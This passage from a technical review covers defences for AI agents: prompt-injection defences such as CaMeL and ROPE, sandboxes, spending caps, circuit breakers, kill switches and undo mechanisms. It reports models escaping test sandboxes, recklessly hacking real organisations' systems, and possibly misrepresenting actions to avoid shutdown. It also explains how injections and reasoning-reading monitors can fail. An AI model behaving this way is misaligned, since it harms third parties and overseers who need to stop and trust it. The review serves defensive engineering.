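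Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Under mild assumptions, any system of two or more CaMeL agents with an untrusted tool provably needs some such protection, because securing each agent separately isn't enough.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read anything and choose its tools as it goes, without a fixed plan. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and trusted account details, then sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as a payee's account number. The rule might require the number to appear in the request, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's own records. Before any action that changes something, ordinary code looks for the exact number in those places and blocks the action if it isn't there.

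An injected instruction can still influence what a ROPE agent tries to do, but rewording the instruction won't make the checker accept an account number it would otherwise reject. The quality of the rules depends on the model that writes them. In one test, 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers prevented the models from loosening the default rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

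### Attack success and task completion

The table compares agents with and without each defence. MultiAgentDojo is a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. AssetOpsBench tests teams of agents on industrial maintenance, AgentDyn tests agents on tasks that force them to change their plans, and OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer.

| Defence | Benchmark and model | Attack success | Task completion |
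|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policies | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | From 152 successful attacks to none | From 75.0% to 59.0% in office work, and from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking |
| CaMeL in each agent | MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | From 36.1% to 0.5% | |
| CaMeL in each agent | MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 | From 1.5% to 0.0% | |
| Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, average of five models | From 12.9% to 0.0% | |
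| CaMeL in each agent | AssetOpsBench, average of five models | | Fell by 21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, average of five models | | Fell by a further 3.2 points |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, four older models | | Fell to 0% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | From 49.6% to 0.3% | From 46.7% to 36.7% |
| CaMeL for computer use | OSWorld, frontier models | | Kept up to 57% of the original performance |

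All of these defences stop nearly every attack in their tests, so they differ mainly in how much work the agent can still do. CaMeL seems to limit agents less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points with it. Stronger models are probably better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn may therefore be due partly to the older models in that test and partly to tasks that suit it badly. Three of ROPE's five authors also helped to create AgentDyn, so other researchers need to confirm ROPE's lead there.

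How much a defence reduces task completion can depend on the benchmark. The policy engine Progent left task completion on AgentDojo about the same, but Ma and colleagues found that it cut GPT-4o-mini's completion on AgentDyn from 46.7 to 6.7 percent.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the MultiAgentDojo benchmark without any added defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. They cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model they tried. Other developers have tested their designs against attacks that adapt. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful adaptive attacks on its design, CoDA, in AgentDojo, but the researchers gave CoDA a correct policy for each task, which a company would have to write itself.

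### What a guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add an action to the plan, however cleverly an attacker words the text. This guarantee assumes that the request itself is trustworthy. If Maria copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into her request, the privileged model treats that paragraph as her instruction.

The guarantee also doesn't cover false information in the expected form. Suppose supplier B bills for 400 chairs but delivers 350. The quarantined model extracts the number and the interpreter labels it, both correctly, but the company still overpays. The label records where the number came from, but detecting the error requires another source, such as the warehouse's delivery record.

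Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their tests with fixed attacks. ROPE's guarantee covered none of them. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that an attacker could edit.

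Labels can also miss indirect influence. For example, a program might set "approved" to true, then change it to false if an email contains a complaint. If there is no complaint, the second step never runs, and CaMeL's interpreter may still treat "approved" as trusted even though the email determined its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, which other researchers had found in CaMeL.

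FIDES has a similar limit. If the procurement agent asks supplier B for a better price only when supplier A is cheaper, supplier B can infer from the request that supplier A is cheaper. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks, because doing so would block almost any visible action by the agent after it had read something confidential.

### How much flexibility do agents need?

The main objection to these designs is that they limit an agent's ability to respond to what it finds, which is the reason people use agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of their CaMeL agents' failures came from plans made before the agent had seen the data. If the contract price doesn't match supplier B's invoice, an ordinary agent might search for a later amendment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already included that step.

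ROPE allows new steps but can still block legitimate work. In one test, a user asked an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it by following the instructions in the bill. The company's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, just as it would have blocked one to a fraudster's account.

Many tasks don't require an agent to let untrusted text determine which actions it takes or in what order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant should very rarely have to do so. Costa and colleagues' classification of the AgentDojo tasks supports this for office work, where the right steps depended on the data in only 2 of 40 tasks. But the steps depended on the data in 7 of 16 banking tasks and 9 of 21 Slack tasks, so the argument is weaker for an agent that handles money.

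Open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. In the *AutoDojo* tests by Ma and colleagues, 87.5 percent of attacks on GPT-4o-mini without a defence succeeded when the user asked it to do whatever a document said, compared with at most 63.9 percent for more specific requests. A company that stops allowing such open-ended requests loses some convenience but removes the easiest target for attackers.

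For the procurement agent, a reasonable compromise is to use a fixed plan for routine invoices and send the exceptions to a person. A payment to a new supplier would wait until somebody had checked the account number and added it to the company's records, as many accounts departments already require.

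## What limits the damage when an agent misbehaves?

Policy engines and defences against prompt injection let some harmful actions through because a rule is missing or a false value looks genuine. Containment limits how much damage those actions can do. A sandbox restricts which systems an agent can reach, a bulkhead keeps one agent's failure away from the others, a rate or spending limit restricts how fast an agent can act, and a circuit breaker or stop control halts it. Engineers and regulators developed all of these for other systems.

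### Sandboxes and segments

A sandbox is a computing environment that gives a program access only to listed files, programs and network connections. The idea comes from 1960s operating systems, which kept each program in its own area of memory so that a faulty one couldn't overwrite the others. In 1979 Unix gained a command that confined a program to one part of the file system. In 1993 Robert Wahbe and colleagues used the word "sandboxing" for a way to run untrusted code safely inside another program.

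The procurement agent's software could run in a sandbox with two connections, one to the language model and one to the gateway that checks tool calls. The gateway, outside the sandbox, holds the password for the finance system. If the agent runs an attacker's command, it can damage files in the sandbox but cannot directly reach the finance system. Sandboxing is a direct adoption, because the operating system blocks any other connection regardless of which program requests it. It does not prevent harm done through a permitted connection, such as a payment to the wrong account.

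Network segmentation limits damage by separating agents from one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that relies on a third-party scheduling component. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent isn't separated from the others, moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase its traces.

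### The test incidents of 2026

Isolation limits damage only if it is actually in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking skill in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 old test runs. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

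In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A scan of about 481 million records then found no others as severe. Each of the runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that could intervene would have had plenty of time to do so. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such tests, and only after they had finished.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to state what is off limits as an instruction ("you should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment, which may be false. In Anthropic's own tests, a live monitor now blocks attempts to leave the sandbox,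 ends the task and alerts a person.

A correctly configured sandbox can fail too. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. When Anthropic checked its internal evaluations, it found no escapes but did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

The model's own judgement was a weak second safeguard. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and noted that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. In September it concluded instead that the models had tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the record of that incident, it usually continued,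 so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Some monitors relied on the model's own account of what was happening. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that checks network connections directly doesn't depend on what the model writes about them.

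These models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But an accounts department could just as easily misconfigure its sandbox. Before the procurement agent starts, a script could try to reach the finance system and an outside website from inside the sandbox. If either attempt succeeds, the agent shouldn't start.

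### Bulkheads

A ship's bulkheads are watertight walls that keep a leak in one compartment from sinking the whole ship. Michael Nygard's *Release It!* applied the idea to software. If a program uses one shared pool of connections for every service, a single slow service can tie up all the connections. With a separate pool for each service, the rest of the program keeps working.

Groups of agents can exhaust shared resources in a similar way. In another of the cyber agencies' scenarios, a small flaw makes agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand each other unclear tasks, until the extra messages and tool calls strain the whole system. A company could give each region its own procurement agent, with separate memory, computing allowance and payment account, so that a poisoned note in one agent's memory would affect only that region's payments.

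Bulkheads help only when the compartments can fail separately. If every regional agent uses the same model, an update that makes the model more error-prone reaches all of them at once. The company can reduce this risk by updating one region first and waiting a week or two before updating the others.

### Rate and spending limits

Rate limits come from network engineering, where they stop one sender from flooding a shared line. A common version is the token bucket. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* new ones an hour, and each action uses one. In any period of *t* hours, the number of actions can't exceed

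*b* + *r* × *t*

With a bucket of five tokens and four new ones an hour, the procurement agent could make at most 37 payments in an eight-hour day. If it can pay up to $10,000 at a time without a manager's approval, it could still pay out $370,000 that day.

A spending limit directly restricts how much money an agent can lose. Suppose the company caps unapproved payments at $40,000 a day and usually takes five working days to discover a fraud. It can lose at most $200,000 through such payments in that time. If that is too much, it can lower the cap or check its payments more often. A daily cap also limits the damage from an agent that splits a large invoice into smaller ones.

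In mosiddi's sample policy for Microsoft's toolkit, an agent can make up to 100 calls a minute, or 144,000 a day. That cap would stop a looping agent from overwhelming a server, but it would hardly limit the loss if the calls were payments.

A spending cap has to include payments that the agent has requested but the bank hasn't yet made. Otherwise a fast agent can exceed the cap before its earlier payments are counted. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) similarly requires firms that use automated trading to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. The cap should also cover all of a company's agents together, since ten agents with separate daily caps of $40,000 could spend $400,000 a day.

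Tight limits block legitimate work at busy times, such as the end of a quarter. The EU rules let a trading firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management staff must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. An accounts department could handle an urgent payment the same way, without raising the cap for other payments.

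### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service that the program calls. It can be closed, open or half-open. While it is closed, calls go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit, and the breaker counts failures. When the failures pass a threshold, the breaker opens and rejects calls immediately, which spares the program long waits and gives the service time to recover. After a set period, it becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. It closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

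A circuit breaker that counts errors works for ordinary services because a failing service usually returns errors or doesn't answer, but a misbehaving agent may produce only successful responses. When the procurement agent pays a fraudster, the finance system returns the same confirmation as for a genuine supplier. In the cyber agencies' scenario of overloaded agents, some agents start inventing results, which others accept as true. In both cases, the breaker would stay closed and let the agents continue.

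The breaker therefore needs a signal that doesn't come from the agent's own results. Refusals by the policy engine are quick and easy to count, but they reveal only violations that someone has written a rule for. Unusual patterns, such as several payments to recently changed accounts, can reveal others. Matching each payment with an order and a delivery record is better evidence, if the agent can't edit those records. Complaints from unpaid suppliers are even more reliable, but they may arrive weeks later.

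For a procurement agent that makes about 30 payments a day, a company might start with these thresholds:

| State | What the agent may do | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Pay invoices within its limits | The breaker opens after one payment without a matching order, two payments in a day to accounts changed in the past month, or five refusals by the policy engine in an hour |
| Open | Read invoices and prepare payments, but send none | A named employee finds and fixes the cause, then sets the breaker to half-open |
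| Half-open | Send ten payments, each after an employee has checked it | The breaker closes if all ten are correct and opens again at the first wrong one |

The numbers are only a starting point, and the company can test them like any new rule before they block anything. Thresholds that are too sensitive let outsiders stop the company's payments by sending emails that provoke refusals. If the thresholds are too loose, a patient fraudster can stay below them.

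An agent's circuit breaker also differs from an ordinary software breaker because a person, rather than a timer, moves it out of the open state. An overloaded service may recover in ten minutes, but an agent with a false bank account number in its memory will still have it after the wait. The European Commission similarly requires trading firms to count how often an automated strategy has run and to disable the system after a preset number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on. The circuit breaker is a structural transfer because engineers can keep the automatic halt but have to replace both the signal that triggers it and the reset.

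### Error budgets

A circuit breaker reacts to a burst of trouble. Site reliability engineering, a discipline that began at Google, offers a way to judge performance over a longer period. Engineers choose a measurement, such as the share of requests a website answers correctly, and set a target for it, called a service-level objective. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. A website with a target of 99.9 percent uptime may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team can take risks with new features until it uses up the budget, and then it concentrates on reliability.

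Microsoft's toolkit applies this model to safety. mosiddi explains that when more than 1 percent of an agent's actions violate policy, the toolkit automatically restricts the agent until its score recovers. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, the budget allows 100 violations a day.

Tasks can involve many actions, so a small error rate per action can affect most of them. If violations are independent and each action complies with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* actions without a violation is *p*ⁿ. For 100 actions at 99 percent, this is

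0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that just meets the target would complete only about 37 percent of such tasks without violating policy. To raise that to 99 percent, it could commit only about one violation in 10,000 actions.

Violations are probably not independent, because one misunderstanding can affect a whole task. Suppose the day's 10,000 actions consist of 100 tasks with 100 actions each. If the 100 violations are scattered at random, about 63 tasks contain at least one. If they all occur in a single task, the agent's score is still 99 percent and the other tasks are clean, but that one task may be a disaster.

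An average suits uptime because one minute of downtime usually does about as much harm as another, and the website works normally afterwards. Policy violations vary far more in the harm they do. Ninety-nine ledger entries in the wrong category might take an afternoon to correct, while a single $400,000 payment to a fraudster could be impossible to recover. The score counts that payment the same as one misfiled entry. The harm also depends on whether the policy engine blocked the action or only recorded it.

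The score can also improve without the agent becoming safer. An agent with 140 violations in 10,000 actions exceeds the 1 percent limit. If it then rereads every contract, adding 5,000 harmless actions, the same 140 violations make up only 0.93 percent. Restricting an agent to harmless actions could have the same effect, so a recovered score doesn't show that anyone has fixed the cause.

Serious errors may be too rare to measure in time. If an agent makes *n* payments without a serious error, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, again assuming that errors are independent. To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the company would need 30,000 payments without a serious error. At 30 a day, that takes nearly three years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

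Error budgets transfer well to agents' frequent, minor faults, such as misfiled entries and unnecessary tool calls, but they are only an analogy for rare and severe harm. A company could give the procurement agent a 1 percent error budget for minor violations and none for payments to unverified accounts, so that the first such payment trips the circuit breaker.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms have learned that an automated system can cause large losses when nobody can stop it quickly. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million after a software failure on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened.

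Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked his work. The missed server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the function when a customer's order was complete, without retesting the function. When the new system went live, it activated the old function on that server, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades.

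The market was filling these orders, so a circuit breaker that counted rejected orders probably would not have tripped. Comparing the orders that left the system with those that entered it would have revealed the problem, but Knight had no adequate control for this. The equivalent for the procurement agent is to compare payments with purchase orders.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error connected with the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't review them. Senior employees later saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders.

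Knight also had no procedure for halting the system. Its engineers looked for the fault while orders were still going out. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The SEC concluded that technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### What regulators require

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 to prevent such failures in November 2010. Its text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset financial limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

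Knight had reviewed its controls under this rule, mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. In the certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. A company that checks its agents' controls against a list of existing ones could make the same mistake, because the list doesn't show which controls are missing.

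The EU rules are more explicit about stopping. A trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". To cancel orders selectively, it must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them, though the firm doesn't need one button for all its systems.

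Nine years later, national supervisors still oversee these controls unevenly. In February, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on algorithmic trading that focuses on areas where their practices have diverged, including pre-trade controls and testing. It also briefly discusses the use of AI in trading.

Stopping an agent takes more steps than cancelling orders, because an agent can act through many systems and may have started other agents. For the procurement agent, one decision should trigger the following steps:

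1. The gateway rejects every new tool call from the agent and its sub-agents.
2. The authorisation server revokes their tokens and issues no new ones.
3. The finance system holds any payments that are still waiting to go out.
4. The software around the model ends the agent's process and saves its prompt and logs for investigators.

A stop begins at the gateway because ending the process alone could leave sub-agents and scheduled jobs running, and telling the model to stop is not enough either. Stopping an agent can't undo a sent email or a completed payment, and it may leave work half finished, which is a problem for methods that reverse an agent's actions.

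### Who holds the stop control, and how do they test it?

Under the EU rules, a trading firm's compliance staff must have access to the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does. The trader in charge of an algorithm monitors it, as do risk control staff who don't report to the trader. This arrangement also suits agents. An accounts manager with a payment deadline has a reason to hesitate before stopping a procurement agent, so someone in security should be able to stop it without the manager's consent. Restarting it could require both of them.

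A company that rents an agent should be able to cut off the agent at the company's own gateway without calling the vendor, much as the American rule requires brokers to run most controls themselves. The agent must have no access to this shutoff control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. The spending cap and circuit breaker should work automatically because people can be slow to react.

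EU trading firms must test every year whether their systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Their monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of an event, and they must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

A company could test its stop control by having the procurement agent pay a batch of fictitious invoices on a copy of the finance system. An employee who doesn't know when the test will happen would have to notice a problem and stop the agent. The company would record how long this took, how many payments went out before the agent stopped, and whether any sub-agent still had access. It should repeat the drill after adding a new tool, since the tool may not go through the gateway.

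Microsoft's toolkit includes nine templates for deliberately causing faults. Those mosiddi names include network delays, tool timeouts, model provider failures and corrupted memory. The first three mostly test whether a system copes with errors. Corrupted memory is closer to the harder case, in which the agent keeps working and its results look normal. The fictitious invoices should therefore include some that are wrong but look correct.

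Tests can themselves cause damage. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery exercise with test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. EU firms must test their algorithms in an environment separate from the one that handles real trades. Before a drill with the procurement agent, someone should confirm that the copy of the finance system can't send real money.

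## Can an agent's actions be undone?

Some of an agent's actions, such as a ledger entry, are easy to correct, but others are permanent. Engineers therefore pair an action with a second one that compensates for it, or delay risky actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. Both methods come from database transactions.

### Why a single transaction can't cover the task

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or don't take effect at all. Suppose a ledger entry debits one account and credits another, and the database crashes between the two. When it restarts, it discards the debit. The database normally hides the changes from other users until the transaction commits, meaning that its changes become permanent, so they don't see the half-finished entry.

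This works because one system controls all the data, whereas paying an invoice also involves a bank and the supplier's mail server. Separate databases can use two-phase commit, in which every system first guarantees to a coordinator that it can complete its change, and the coordinator then tells them all to commit or all to cancel. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) warns that this can leave agents blocked while the outcome is uncertain. An agent that waited over the weekend for a supplier's answer could keep part of the ledger locked until Monday. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't support such a protocol anyway.

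### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga gives up the all-or-nothing guarantee. Its steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, take effect one by one, and each has a compensating action, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The order is reversed because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For the $18,400 invoice, the procurement agent's saga might look like this:

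| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve $18,400 in the purchasing budget | Release the reservation |
| 2 | Record the payment in the ledger | Add a reversing entry |
| 3 | Pay the supplier | Ask the supplier to return the money |
| 4 | Email the supplier a payment notice | Send a correction |

Suppose the mail server rejects the notice, so step 4 fails. The system asks the supplier for the money back, adds a reversing entry to the ledger and releases the budget. If the supplier returns the money, the accounts balance again, but the company has left a valid invoice unpaid because of an email problem. If the supplier refuses and the system reverses the ledger entry anyway, the ledger will show no payment even though the money has gone.

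Resending the notice until it goes through would be better, since a failed notice doesn't make the payment wrong. Software designers often divide a saga at a point of no return, here the payment. Every step before it needs a reliable compensating action, and software should be able to repeat every later step until it succeeds.

### Degrees of reversibility

A reversing entry in a ledger compensates for the original entry but doesn't erase it, since both remain on record. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change.

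A budget reservation that nobody else has noticed is reversible. An order that can be cancelled for a $50 fee isn't fully reversible, but it is compensable, because the company can reach an acceptable result at a known cost. An email that reveals supplier A's prices to supplier B is neither, because deleting the message doesn't make supplier B forget the prices.

A payment can fall into any of these groups. The company can cancel a payment still waiting in its own finance system, and it can ask an honest supplier for a refund or a credit on the next invoice, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. A single label on the payment tool is therefore not enough. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier also looks at the values the agent passes to a tool, and it treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

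A draft set of labels, prepared with AI assistance, covers 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are classed as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. The exact share is uncertain, but many common tools clearly make changes that can't be undone.

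### Putting irreversible steps last

A completed step needs compensation only if a later step fails. If the later steps fail independently with probabilities *p*ᵢ₊₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that step *i* will need compensation is

*r*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ₊₁)(1 − *p*ᵢ₊₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose the agent paid first and then did the other three steps, each with a 2 percent chance of failure. If the company reversed the payment whenever one of them failed, *r* would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. At 30 payments a day, the company would have to recover about nine payments in a five-day week. If the agent paid last, *r* would be zero.

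An agent should finish every check and reversible step before it does anything irreversible. If one of those steps depends on an irreversible action, a person should approve that action beforehand. Tallam similarly requires company policy to explicitly authorise any action that nobody can compensate for.

Since the agent chooses the order of its steps, software outside the agent has to enforce this rule. For example, the gateway could reject a payment request until the budget reservation and the ledger entry exist.

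### Preventing a second payment

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether a step has failed. The finance system may pay the supplier but lose its connection before it can confirm the payment. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains, an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice.

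An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a supplier's address is idempotent, but sending money isn't. An idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended operation, can make a payment behave as if it were:

1. The gateway creates a key from the supplier and invoice number and sends it with the payment request.
2. The finance system queues the payment for the bank and saves the key and the result, all in one database transaction.
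3. The connection fails before the gateway receives the result.
4. The gateway sends the request again with the same key.
5. The finance system finds the key, makes no new payment and returns the saved result.

The receiving system has to do this check, and a log on the agent's side can't replace it. If a bank doesn't accept such keys, the gateway should look up the payment's status before retrying, and ask a person if the status is unclear.

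Agent systems can adopt idempotency keys directly as long as ordinary software creates the keys. When retrying, a conventional program resends an identical request, but a language model may write a new one with a slightly different description. A key based on the request's wording would then change, and the finance system would treat the retry as a second payment. A key based on the invoice number stays the same, though the company has to add an instalment number for invoices it pays in parts.

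An agent can also repeat an action after engineers restore it from a saved copy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own state, such as its prompt, from the state of the world. If the copy was saved just before a payment, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, lists such duplicate actions among the most serious failures of recovery.

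### Holding actions until the task is complete

Staging means holding an action back until the rest of the work has succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix to do this for agents' tool calls. Each tool has a small adapter that specifies whether the tool's effects are reversible. Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. When the agent requests an irreversible action, such as sending an email, Atomix reports the email as queued. The email goes out only when the whole group of actions commits, and Atomix discards it if the group fails.

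Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, for example because another step had failed:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails in a separate check. Two older techniques matched Atomix's score of zero, but only after programmers wrote more code for the email tool. The last row matters most in practice because a single wrong label removed most of the protection.

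In another test, GPT-4.1 attempted 30 customer service tasks while 30 percent of tool calls went wrong. With Atomix, the agent finished 57 percent of the tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Restoring a saved state was about as effective, at 53 percent, but none of the other six methods exceeded 7 percent. The failure rate was deliberately extreme, so these numbers don't predict performance in ordinary use.

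Staging works for the payment notice, because nothing else depends on it, but not for a question to the supplier whose answer the agent needs before it can continue. Staging also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If Atomix releases a payment and the email that follows keeps failing, Atomix can only stop and report what has already gone out.

### Systems that undo an agent's work

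Few designs for agents include any way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

An early example is the Gorilla Execution Engine, proposed in *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) when agents were less capable. *GoEX* argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. The system therefore let the agent act, showed the user the result and offered an undo. If an action couldn't be undone, the system limited the damage by restricting which services the agent could access.

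A developer could supply the undo action, or a language model could write it. For files and databases, the system could test the model's undo on a small copy first. Patil and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee the undo would work, but they hoped to let the model "be wrong at most once" by recording which undo actions had worked. Even one mistake could be serious if it were a large payment. Their safer option for databases kept the transaction open until the user accepted the result, which could make other users wait.

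Chang and Geng applied sagas to groups of agents. In SagaLLM, language models plan the work, and the system pairs each operation with a compensating one. It also records which operations depend on one another, so it can work out what to undo after a failure. Separate agents check the plans, because a model can lose track of its instructions. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to reschedule a family dinner after a relative's flight was delayed. Its new plan sent the host out and left the oven unattended, which the task forbade. The experiments, from March 2025, used planning puzzles, so they show more about keeping a schedule consistent than about reversing real bookings.

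*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves recovery out of the model's plan and into software that records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, compensates for each completed action and reports to the agent what it has undone. This is a structural transfer of the saga, because the log replaces the fixed list of steps that a programmer would have written.

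On customer service tasks with predictable failures, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. On three new problems with failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned, RAC succeeded in eight of nine runs and SagaLLM in four. In another test, without limits on time or cost, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, though, because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code to get it to run.

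In one of the new problems, a textbook saga, the agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings because the third always failed. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but the failures suggest that better reasoning doesn't by itself make recovery reliable.

*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which a dedicated undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions and can reverse a group of them, depending on a severity score. POLAR itself looks for a way to reverse an action before the agent takes it, and rejects the action if reversal is too unlikely to succeed.

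### Should every tool name its own undo?

In most of the RAC tests, a language model had to work out which tool would undo which. Perera and colleagues propose that the developers of each tool should specify this in advance. They add a field to the tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol:

```
{
  "name": "reserve_budget",
  "annotations": {
    "x-compensation-tool": "release_budget"
  }
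}
```

The developers would write this once, and any agent that used the tool could rely on it. The protocol's existing labels can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but Waghmare and Sufi note that these labels don't directly identify a way to undo the tool's action or the cost of doing so.

Software needs more than the name of an undo action to run it reliably. To release the right reservation, for example, it needs the reservation number from the earlier result. If no one has specified where to find that number, RAC uses a language model to infer it. A useful description of the undo action would also include its deadline, cost and required permission.

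The named action may not work in every situation either. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented undo for a command in Git, a system that tracks versions of files. The undo restored the files, but if the user was partway through combining two versions, it lost the record of that unfinished work. Developers should therefore test an undo under realistic conditions before they advertise it.

Missing names are more dangerous, because when RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as one that changes nothing. An email tool has no undo, so RAC could report a complete rollback after the agent had sent confidential prices to a supplier. A safer default is to treat every tool without a named undo as irreversible, unless its developers have shown that it only reads data.

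### When an agent deletes the live database

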